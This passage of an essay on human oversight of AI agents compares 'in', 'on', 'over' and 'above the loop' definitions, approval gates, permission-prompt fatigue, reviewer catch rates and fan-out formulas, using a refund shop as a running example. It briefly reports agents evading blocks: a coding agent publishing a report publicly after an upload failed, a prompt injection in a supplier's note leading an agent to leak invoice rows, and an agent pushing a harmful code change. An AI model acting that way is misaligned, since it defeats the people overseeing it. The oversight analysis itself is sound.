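These definitions do not clearly cover the clerk who can halt refunds from a dashboard. The clerk is neither in the loop nor out of it, and is over the loop only if stopping a payment counts as adjusting a parameter. The GPS example does not help much, because a driver who chooses the route and holds the steering wheel looks closer to being in the loop.

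A year later, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) changed the definition in the second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). The label became "human-over-the-loop (or human-on-the-loop)", and the person now had a monitoring or supervisory role and could take over if the model failed or something unexpected happened. This added a requirement, although the PDPC described it as a clarification. Under the first edition, a person could be over the loop by changing a setting now and then, without monitoring anything.

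The word "on" may have come from the EU. In the foreword, Singapore's communications minister, S Iswaran, credited feedback from taking part in the European expert group and a similar one at the OECD. The European Commission had also named Singapore as a country whose guidelines it wanted to compare with its own. But the PDPC's definition leaves out the design cycle and includes the power to take over, which makes it closer to the Air Force's than to the EU's. Nothing in the framework suggests that anyone consulted the Air Force.

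The PDPC's new edition still used "over the loop" in its old sense in places. It kept the GPS example and also described Suade Labs, a company whose software helps banks follow financial regulations. Suade put its users in the loop for the software's results, because interpreting them takes expertise and mistakes are expensive. It used "over the loop" for tuning the model to suit users, some of whom would rather see false alarms than miss something, while others prefer the reverse. As in 2019, the term here means adjusting a parameter, and no one has to monitor the system or be ready to take control of it.

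Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The Governance Framework for AI* also gave accountants the 2019 definition. It uses the same doctor and GPS examples, which show where the definition came from. An accountant who learned the term there could be using it in a way that fits the first edition but not the second.

### Matching the label to the harm

Singapore also gave companies a two-by-two grid for choosing a label, with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. In the worked example, an online shop wants AI to recommend food to its customers. The severity is low because customers can ignore a bad recommendation, so the shop can leave people out of the loop even if bad recommendations are common.

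The second edition added considerations outside the grid, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. The PDPC noted that having a human in the loop would be unworkable in high-speed financial trading. Air Force planners had made the same argument about speed for drones, but the PDPC could have reached it independently by comparing a computer's reaction time with a person's.

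The PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, a short sheet for companies, then combined the two axes, severity and probability of harm, into a single scale from low to high. "Out of the loop" is at the low end, "over" in the middle and "in" at the high end. The sheet is easier to use, but it hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones, which matters to the refund shop. Suppose the agent overpays one refund in ten by $5, and one refund in 100,000 is a $50,000 fraud. Each problem costs the shop an average of 50 cents per refund, so both could easily end up at the same point on the scale. On the grid they are in opposite corners, and the shop can see that it should hold the enormous refund for a clerk and let the small mistakes go.

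### Approval checkpoints for agents

Singapore's third attempt dealt with agents. The government announced it in Davos on January 22, 2026, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. In that version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA wrote that "human-in-the-loop" has to be adapted because people trust capable agents too easily, and that continuous oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale.

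IMDA therefore asks companies to pick the points at which an agent must stop for approval. These include high-stakes decisions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Unusual behavior can also trigger a stop, such as when an agent chooses a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain amount. If the approvers can't be reached, the agent's request should fail by default.

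In place of in, over and out, the framework describes four levels of involvement, which IMDA credits to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

| Level | When a person must approve | At the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | A clerk approves each order lookup, message and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, and the person can step in at any time | A clerk approves each payment and can take over the conversation |
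| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures | A clerk approves only refunds above $200 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never | Someone may audit the refunds afterwards |

A shop could advertise "human in the loop" at any of the first three levels, whether a clerk approves every lookup or only a handful of large refunds. The levels are more informative than that label because they refer to particular actions. The fourth level's name slightly overstates the person's role, since someone who only audits an agent afterward has not observed it at work.

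Whether a person stays in the loop can depend on how long an approval lasts, as one of the framework's case studies shows. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking. It needs approval to modify them, which lasts for one session, and approval to run commands, which can be permanent for a project or a command. An engineer who gives permanent approval is in the loop for the first run but not for later ones. Tencent addresses part of this risk by monitoring for suspicious commands. For example, the agent may have to ask again if a familiar command to fetch a document also includes an instruction to write an unexpected file.

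In another case study, the recruitment software company X0PA keeps people involved in shortlisting and final selection. Its agents score each candidate and explain the ranking, and recruiters can override them. A recruiter could still approve a shortlist without looking at anyone the agents had ranked near the bottom, so X0PA trains users to expect mistakes about candidates with unconventional careers or little data.

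In the newest part of the framework, IMDA advises companies to audit the reviewers as well as the agent. Companies should track how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, because a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping. They should also track response times, since very quick approvals may mean that reviewers are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, and checking that reviewers have the expertise to judge the agent's work.

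"May" is the right word here because a low override rate can be correct. If the refund agent is wrong once in 100 cases, a perfect clerk who sees 400 refunds a day will reject four of them. That 1% override rate would look bad on a chart, so the shop needs a separate estimate of the agent's error rate before it can interpret the clerk's override rate. Even so, this is a big change from 2019, when the framework required the human to be well informed but did not require companies to check what the human did with the information.

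### Consultancies move people above the loop

*The agentic organization*, which McKinsey published on September 26, 2025, forecast that "humans will be mostly positioned above the loop to steer and direct outcomes" and within the loop only selectively, "where human contact matters". Singapore's IMDA has a different reason for keeping people in the loop. It would have a clerk check a payment because the payment is hard to undo, while McKinsey would keep the clerk for customers who want to talk to a person. A large refund to a customer who is happy to deal with software would get a human check under IMDA's approach but possibly not under McKinsey's.

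With people above the loop, McKinsey expects the cost of handling one more case to fall toward the cost of the computing. A clerk paid $20 an hour who spends 72 seconds on each refund adds 40 cents to its cost, while a manager who sets a refund ceiling once a month adds almost nothing. The firm reports that a team of two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 agents that run a whole process, such as closing a company's books. That is 10 to 50 agents per person. Nobody can read everything that 50 busy agents do, so McKinsey proposes that other agents do much of the checking, with "critic" agents challenging results and "guardrail" agents enforcing policy.

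McKinsey expects the amount of oversight people can provide to limit the use of agents, and warns that governance could become a bottleneck. It aims for "enough oversight to manage risk without pulling agents back to human speed". The Air Force responded to the same problem by moving people from "in" the loop to "on" it, and McKinsey moves them one step further, to "above" it.

These figures come from McKinsey's experience with unnamed clients, and the firm sells advice on this kind of reorganization. They are good evidence of how McKinsey uses the phrase, but weak evidence that the arrangement works. By the article's count, 89% of organizations were still run on the industrial-age model, so "above the loop" was mainly a prediction about where people would go.

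Alexis Krivkovich, one of the article's lead authors, explained the phrase in the McKinsey podcast *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn't—yet*. With a human in the loop, she said, agents do some parts of a process and pass it to a person who does others. With a human above the loop, the agents do most or all of the core process and the person's role becomes "judgment on top". Her example was the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside the courts. McKinsey had worked with it on agents that assemble a case's timeline, review the facts, consider both sides and reach a summary decision. A human then has to ask, "Do I agree with the decision the agents have come to?"

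That sounds very much like being in the loop. If no decision goes out until the arbitrator agrees, the arbitrator has the same role as the doctor in Singapore's example. Krivkovich seems to classify people by how much of the work they do, whereas Singapore classifies them by whether anything can happen without them. Both distinctions are useful, but they lead to different labels in this case. A company that copied the arbitration example would build an approval step, but one that copied the September article, in which managers define policies and look at outliers, might not.

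McKinsey's other publications do not settle what the labels mean. *Taking a human-centered approach to the agentic AI future*, a McKinsey newsletter from early 2026, tells organizations to decide where people stay in the loop and where they move above it, but defines neither term. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* has a category called "agent-led with humans in the loop", in which agents do more of the work but rely on people for critical decisions. An insurer that read only the second publication would think that a person who decides one claim in a hundred is in the loop, which is true for that one claim.

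Deloitte defines the labels differently. It uses "on the loop" to mean overseeing the results of AI decisions, and writes that most organizations already accept that humans must do this. "In the loop" means working iteratively with AI, "passing work back and forth". This is close to Krivkovich's shared work, and someone could do it without having the power to approve or refuse anything. Deloitte addresses that power separately, recommending that override privileges and escalation paths be built into the software because the charts companies use to assign responsibility are based on the assumption that authority stays fixed.

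The phrase has already spread beyond the consultancies. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn't—yet*, a university summary of the podcast, explains "humans above the loop" as workers who "supervise, evaluate, and guide AI-driven processes". This documented borrowing loosens the meaning again, because most people would call supervising a process being "on the loop".

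### Ten positions around one loop

Software companies have added more labels. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI agents, describes a loop in which an AI system perceives, decides, acts and gets feedback, and lists ten positions. Besides in, on, above, over and out of the loop, a human can be before it, behind it, around it or in command. In the tenth, the human does the work and the AI is in the loop.

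Some of the additions help by separating two jobs that "above the loop" combines. A person *before* the loop sets goals and parameters in advance, while a person *behind* it reviews results afterwards. The refund manager does both. But Red Hat also keeps "above" for people who set goals and boundaries without taking part in operations, and a $200 ceiling seems to fit both "before" and "above".

Other labels overlap in the same way. Red Hat's human *in* the loop may be a clinician who approves a diagnosis or a person who labels training data, which is the machine-learning sense of the phrase. Labeling initial data is also an example of being *before* the loop. The human *over* the loop is like the one above it, but also has a veto. Singapore used "over" in 2019 to mean changing the settings and in 2020 to mean supervising, while Red Hat uses it for the authority of an executive who can cancel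 a marketing campaign.

The meaning of "human in command" changed the most. Muller used it for the question of whether society should use AI for a job at all, while Red Hat uses it for strict, direct control over a subordinate tool, such as a surgeon's command of a robot or a pilot's authority over an autopilot. Red Hat's usage matches the aviation sense, wherever the term came from. The autopilot example fits poorly, because an autopilot flies the plane by itself while the pilot watches and can take over, which Red Hat itself calls "on the loop."

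With so many schemes in circulation, the same job can have several labels:

| What the person does | What organizations call it |
|---|---|
| Agrees to a decision before it takes effect | "In" for the PDPC and ML6; "above" in McKinsey's arbitration example |
| Sets limits before the system runs | "Before" or "above" for Red Hat; arguably part of "on" for the European Commission |
| Oversees results without approving each one | "On" for Deloitte; "behind" for Red Hat if it happens afterwards |
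| Labels data for training | "In" and "before" for Red Hat |

### Critics with something to sell

By 2026 some company advisers had turned against the oldest label, "human in the loop". Chen, who runs AI strategy for the Americas at the consultancy Board of Innovation, complains in *The agentic enterprise* that the phrase has become a reflex, and that a checkpoint with no reason behind it is "a bottleneck cosplaying as caution". He wants companies to ask whether a human review changes the outcome. He writes that in "workflow after workflow" it does not, and that companies that admit this will gain an advantage over their competitors.

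Chen earns a living from the redesign that would follow, but his question is still a good one. It asks for the override rate in plainer language. It needs a second question about how much the rare changes are worth. A clerk who approves 9,999 refunds and stops one for $50,000 has changed only one decision in 10,000, but has saved an average of $5 per refund against a labor cost of 40 cents. If a review never changes anything, the agent may be reliable, or the reviewer may have too little time or information to catch its mistakes. Removing the reviewer is sensible in the first case, but in the second it would make a bad process permanent.

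It is less clear that Thomas Davenport, a management scholar, has changed sides. In remarks at an MIT conference that Shimabukuro (2026) transcribed with the help of an AI model, he said he had always been "a big advocate" of human-in-the-loop agentic AI, but that what he had learned about people and agents working together was "really starting to worry me a little bit". In the heading for these remarks, Shimabukuro describes human oversight as becoming performative. Davenport is only one scholar, but his unease is notable because he had recommended the practice.

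### Why the words travel so easily

The new labels reached companies partly for commercial reasons. A company that already has a human in the loop has little reason to pay for advice on getting one. "Above the loop" describes an arrangement it doesn't have yet, which a consultancy can offer to help it adopt. Similarly, a list of ten positions gives a software seller something to discuss with a customer before turning to products. This doesn't make the new labels wrong. IMDA, which doesn't sell consulting, also concluded that people cannot continuously watch everything agents do.

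The labels' vagueness probably helps even more. The PDPC wanted its framework to suit any technology, in any sector, at companies of any size. A definition that has to fit a hospital, an airline and a clothing store cannot specify how long a reviewer gets or what appears on the screen. Each organization fills in those details for itself and can still use the same label. The European guidelines and Singapore's frameworks are also voluntary, so a writer can change a definition without breaking any rule, perhaps without noticing.

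People can therefore agree on a phrase while expecting different arrangements. Suppose the refund shop's lawyer, consultant and software supplier all approve the sentence "a human remains in the loop". The lawyer has read ML6's definition and expects a clerk to sign off on each payment. The consultant follows Deloitte and expects staff and agents to pass work back and forth. The supplier means the people who labeled examples during the agent's training, whose work ended before the shop bought the agent.

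## In the loop: approval before each action

The refund shop's lawyer expects an approval gate, a point in a workflow where the software stops until a person says yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts the ways of controlling an agent into categories, and only one, approval while the agent is running, pauses it for a human decision. Whether the reviewer stops a wrong refund depends on what happens between the agent's proposal and the final record.

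### From proposal to log

The agent first proposes an action, such as paying a customer $60 for a cracked kettle. The approval gate covers only what the agent proposes, so if the agent wrongly decides that a customer deserves nothing, there is no payment to approve and no clerk sees the case. A shop that wants people to check for wrong refusals as well as wrong payments has to send refusals through the gate too.

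The software then holds the payment. To keep the agent from skipping this step, the block has to sit outside the agent, for instance in a payment system that releases money only when a clerk approves. Telling the agent to "ask before paying" is much weaker, since the agent may misread the instruction or follow a fraudster's message instead. The block also has to cover other routes to the same result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. For example, if a clerk refuses a $60 refund, the agent might send a $60 gift card that needs no approval.

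Next, the clerk sees a summary of the case, part of which has to come from a source other than the agent. If the agent misreads a photograph and writes "photo shows cracked kettle", a clerk who sees only that sentence will repeat the mistake. Baum and Laux argue more generally that an overseer's judgment needs to be at least partly independent of the system.

The clerk may also need to see what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the approval prompt doesn't show the copying step. Similarly, a $60 refund for a $60 kettle looks harmless if the screen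 doesn't show that the agent refunded the same kettle yesterday.

The clerk needs time to decide and the authority to refuse. A shop that pays clerks by the number of refunds they clear gives them a reason not to refuse. Some software lets the clerk edit a proposal before approving it, for example by cutting a $90 refund to the correct $60. If the only options are "approve" and "reject", the clerk must either overpay the customer or pay nothing. The approval should apply only to the exact payment the clerk saw, so if the agent later changes the amount or the recipient, the software must request approval again.

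Finally, the software logs the decision. A useful log records the clerk's answer, what was on the screen and how long the clerk looked at it. A list of names and clicks shows that the gate was working, but not whether the clerk read the complaint. Many users of agents don't keep even that basic a record. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did.

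### Ten thousand refunds a day

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds a day and 2% of them are wrong. Clerks at one company catch 90% of those 200 errors and miss 20, while clerks at another catch 30% and miss 140. Both companies have a human in the loop for every refund, so customers could not tell them apart by that label, though a court might distinguish between them.

Carefully reviewing 10,000 refunds a day, at two minutes each, takes about 42 clerks working eight-hour shifts. One person doing all of them in a shift would have under three seconds for each. If clerks earn $20 an hour, the careful shop spends about $6,700 a day, or $37 for each of the 180 errors it catches. Checking every refund loses money unless a wrong refund costs the shop more than that on average.

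Many shops would therefore send only some refunds to a clerk, as Singapore's checkpoints do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to sort them. Software blocks anything that a deny rule forbids, then passes anything that an allow rule permits, and a person decides the rest. Suppose these rules leave 500 refunds for a person to decide, containing 100 of the day's 200 errors. About two clerks could review them at two minutes each. If they caught 90% of those 100 errors, 110 of the day's errors would still get through, which is much worse than 20 but better than the 140 that get past a rushed team that nominally checks everything. The shop would pay out fewer bad refunds than the rushed shop, but it could no longer say that a person approves every refund, as the rushed shop still could.

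*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource for the same reason. It contrasts a guard program that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, which leaves the person tired and used to clicking "approve". Choosing which five to refer is difficult. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions for risk, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A shop whose staff disagree about which refunds are risky can't write a rule to select them.

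Software can also learn the rules from the user's past approvals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who always approves web searches, so the system starts to approve them automatically. This is sensible if the user thought about each search, but if the user was clicking out of habit, the software has turned that habit into a standing permission.

All of these calculations depend on the catch rate, which few organizations are likely to know. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing, because workload, incomplete information or a badly placed review step can weaken it. An organization could test its review process by mixing known errors into the queue.

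### What people do with permission prompts

Some of the best public evidence on approval gates comes from coding agents, which ask a developer for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company gave a figure of 93% and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

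The high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they scrutinize plans more. That may be right, but a plan can also be wrong in more ways. A developer might reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, but would have much less reason to reject a command to list the files in a folder.

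There is better evidence that people find the prompts a burden, because many turn them off. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval, or "YOLO" in slang, was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it analyzed. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains.

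To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the refund shop, clerks with the same catch rates would miss about 173 of the day's 200 errors on average, and about 190 at the later, lower rate.

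Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, which it used to justify auto mode. In that mode, a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, makes most of the approval decisions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer protecting a real database might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful too. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

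From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. The person is then out of the loop for most commands, and goes back to approving them only if the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and wrote in its earlier post that auto mode does not replace careful human review of such changes. In its experiment, a classifier beat the average tester, but Anthropic didn't compare the classifier with an expert who reads every command.

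Being careful in one task doesn't seem to carry over to another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the share was 61%, not significantly lower than for everyone else. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The answers are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers in general, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of a link between caution about code and caution about actions. Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were an exception. They skipped close review less often for several kinds of sensitive action, such as reading secrets or running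 destructive commands.

### A better screen

If people approve bad actions partly because the prompt tells them so little, a better prompt should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were malicious. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
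|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed the reviewer a single statement that the file came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor, with links to the supporting events. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the user's instructions. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organizing it may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after adjustment the estimate ranged from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the organized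 screen and 7 of 30 with the log.

With better information, reviewers took about twice as long and refused slightly more legitimate requests. If the shop's clerks performed the same way, moving from the barest screen to the best one would stop about 62 more bad refunds a day. It would also turn away about 570 more customers who deserved their money, because the shop has 49 good refunds for every bad one. The second number is shaky, since it rests on a difference of seven decisions among the volunteers, but a shop that counts only the errors its clerks catch would not notice these wrongful refusals.

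Even with the simplest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One plausible reason is that half of the requests they saw were malicious, while the testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of safe ones. A refund clerk's work is more like the testers' session. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so the rarity of dangerous commands may explain only part of the gap.

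### Does the person improve the result?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences are expressed as Hedges' *g*, which measures a gap in units of how much individual results vary, so that an accuracy score in one study can be compared with a quality rating in another.

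On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, a small effect). Adding a person often did not improve on what the AI did alone.

When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (+0.19). That gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, because only 34 of the 370 measurements came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Approving a refund is a decision task, while rewriting the agent's draft apology to the customer is a creation task, so a clerk may well add more by rewriting the apology than by approving the refund.

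The relative skill of the person and the machine mattered more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

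These results don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The loss is measured against the AI alone, and a better AI raises that baseline. A team that does worse than an excellent agent alone can still pay out fewer bad refunds than a team that does better than a poor agent alone.

The meta-analysis applies fairly well to approval gates, since people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. But it measures average performance, and a shop may keep a clerk mainly to stop a rare, enormous fraud, which barely affects the average. The experiments also predate current AI agents. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), more recent trials with doctors had similar results. In a 2026 randomized trial, doctors who used AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with AI were not automatically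 better than AI alone.

The experiments may also have understated how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its output and participants got this feedback, the combination tended to beat both the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, it did clearly worse than the better of the two (−0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the true effect behind the positive figure could still be zero, so this is more a promising hypothesis than a finding. The shop could easily try it. A clerk who approves a refund for a cracked kettle usually never hears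 what the warehouse found when the kettle came back, and the shop could pass that on.

Other evidence is more encouraging about human judgment. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors that canceled out. But errors can cancel only if the doctor doesn't copy the machine, and a reviewer at an approval gate normally sees the machine's answer first. The shop could ask clerks for their own verdict before showing them the agent's, at least for large refunds, although this would take longer. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a human reviewer who in 2026 refused a harmful code change that an AI agent was trying to get approved.

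### Is the approver an overseer?

Baum and Laux would say that a clerk who approves refunds at the gate is, in that role, part of the process that produces them rather than its overseer. An overseer, in their sense, is someone on the loop who corrects the process from outside, and who is prepared and in a position to monitor it consciously and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who approves everything without judgment does not qualify. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) put this more strongly in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a paper Baum co-wrote, where they say that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

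If "routine" means without judgment, the claim is nearly true by definition, though "at all" slightly overstates it. Anthropic's testers still refused about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. At that rate, approvers would stop 10 of the shop's 200 errors. Few people would call that a substantial reduction in risk, but Baum and Laux acknowledge that nobody has settled how much is enough. Even if the approver reads nothing, having to wait for approval keeps an agent that malfunctions at midnight from emptying the shop's account by morning, though a timer could do the same.

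If "routine" only means that the gate applies every time, the conclusion is wrong. Baum and Laux themselves allow one person to hold both roles. A clerk who opens the photograph, sees that it shows a different kettle and refuses the refund is both part of the process and correcting it. Their argument still serves as a warning about combining the two jobs, because the person who keeps refunds moving gets used to the agent's way of working and may lose the distance needed to judge it. They propose having someone independent look for patterns across many decisions, and building software that flags when a reviewer's judgment differs from a separate benchmark. In the shop, a second employee could reread a sample of each clerk's approvals.

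Reviewing an AI system's work after the fact does not make the job easy, though. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's past conversations with statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a much smaller load than a refund clerk's, but they still found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. Their doubt was justified for most of the term, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first and used them to update the assistant only once.

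## On the loop: monitoring with the power to intervene

A machine with a person on the loop acts without waiting for that person's approval. The person is useful only if they can notice trouble and stop the machine in time.

### Five delays and a deadline

Stopping a machine takes five steps. A signal has to reach the person, who has to notice it, understand it and decide what to do, and then the stop command has to take effect. Each step takes time, and the total must be shorter than the time until the harm is irreversible:

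*signal + noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping < time to irreversible harm*

Suppose the refund agent announces each payment ten minutes before it sends the money. The dashboard takes a minute to update, and the clerk takes four minutes to notice a strange refund, one to read the case and half a minute to decide. The cancellation takes another half minute to reach the payment system. The total is seven minutes, so the clerk stops the payment in time. On a busy afternoon the clerk might need eight minutes to notice, which raises the total to eleven, and the cancellation arrives after the money has been sent. The shop loses money on these slow cases even if the clerk meets the deadline on average.

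If the agent pays instantly, a clerk can't stop the first bad payment but can still limit the damage. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day pays about seven a minute. If it began paying everyone by mistake, a clerk who took seven minutes to respond would let through about 49 bad refunds, or roughly $2,900 at $60 each. Whether that response is "in time" depends on whether the shop wants to prevent every wrong payment or only to keep its bank account from being emptied.

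A weapon that reacts in seconds leaves its operator almost no time to understand the situation. Suppose a defensive gun gives its operator three seconds between choosing a target and firing. The operator might have time to see the warning and press a button, but not to find out whether the radar has picked up a missile or an airliner. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered the same problem in industrial plants. She wrote that a failure that develops within seconds, with no earlier warning, needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, the plant should not be built. For the gun, an automatic response might be software that stops it from firing into an airliner's route.

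Distance adds to the signal's delay. Self-driving car companies employ remote helpers to advise cars that are unsure how to proceed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists the delays that several companies reported in 2026. A signal between a Waymo robotaxi and a helper takes 150 milliseconds one way if the helper is in the United States, and 250 if the helper is overseas. A car going 30 miles an hour travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. The delay is short compared with the seconds a person needs to understand a street scene, and a quick answer can still be wrong. The senator's office also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a helper gave it incorrect information.

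### The fan-out formula

Companies usually want one person to watch several machines. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out, an estimate of how many robots a person can handle. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its work becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working well again.

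*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If an agent can safely run alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 4 minutes, one person can supervise 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents. The "plus one" is the agent the person is currently helping, which can then run alone for 20 minutes while the person helps the other five. Researchers still use versions of the formula, and *FleetScape* (2026) used one to decide how many drones each operator would supervise in an experiment.

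*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats the result as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. When robots differ, each one's neglect time has to be long enough for the person to deal with all the others. If one of the six agents can run alone for only ten minutes, the person can no longer manage the team, because the other five take up 20 minutes.

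The formula also assumes that the person works without a pause, since six agents that each need 4 minutes out of every 24 take up all 24. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With that limit, the formula gives four agents instead of six.

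Interaction time may also rise above four minutes. Olsen and Goodrich expected it to increase as people took on more robots, because they would have to choose which one to help and then work out what it had been doing. They also pointed out that simply slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time. For most robots the lost speed outweighs the benefit, but a shop worried about fast mistakes might accept slower refunds to give its clerk more time.

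Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding the time a machine spends waiting for its supervisor:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each of the agents waits six minutes for help, the answer is 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3, half the original number.

In an experiment to measure these waits, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Solving a drone's problem took 82 seconds on average. When a drone had to queue because the operator was busy with another, it waited 35 seconds. The delay was longest when an operator who was doing nothing else failed to realize that a drone needed help, averaging 264 seconds and varying widely.

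Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for drones that armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell described these operators as "on-the-loop", a year before the Air Force planners used the phrase. Only three people tried each version of the software, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the original formula predicts too many drones per person even for highly automated systems.

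### When the alerts arrive together

An operator with a low average workload can still be dangerously overloaded when several alarms arrive at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) used tests of single robots to estimate that one operator helping ten of them would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

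Suppose all six agents from the earlier example go wrong at once. The person doesn't get to the last one for 20 minutes. If the harm becomes irreversible after 10 minutes, the person can prevent that in only two of the six cases.

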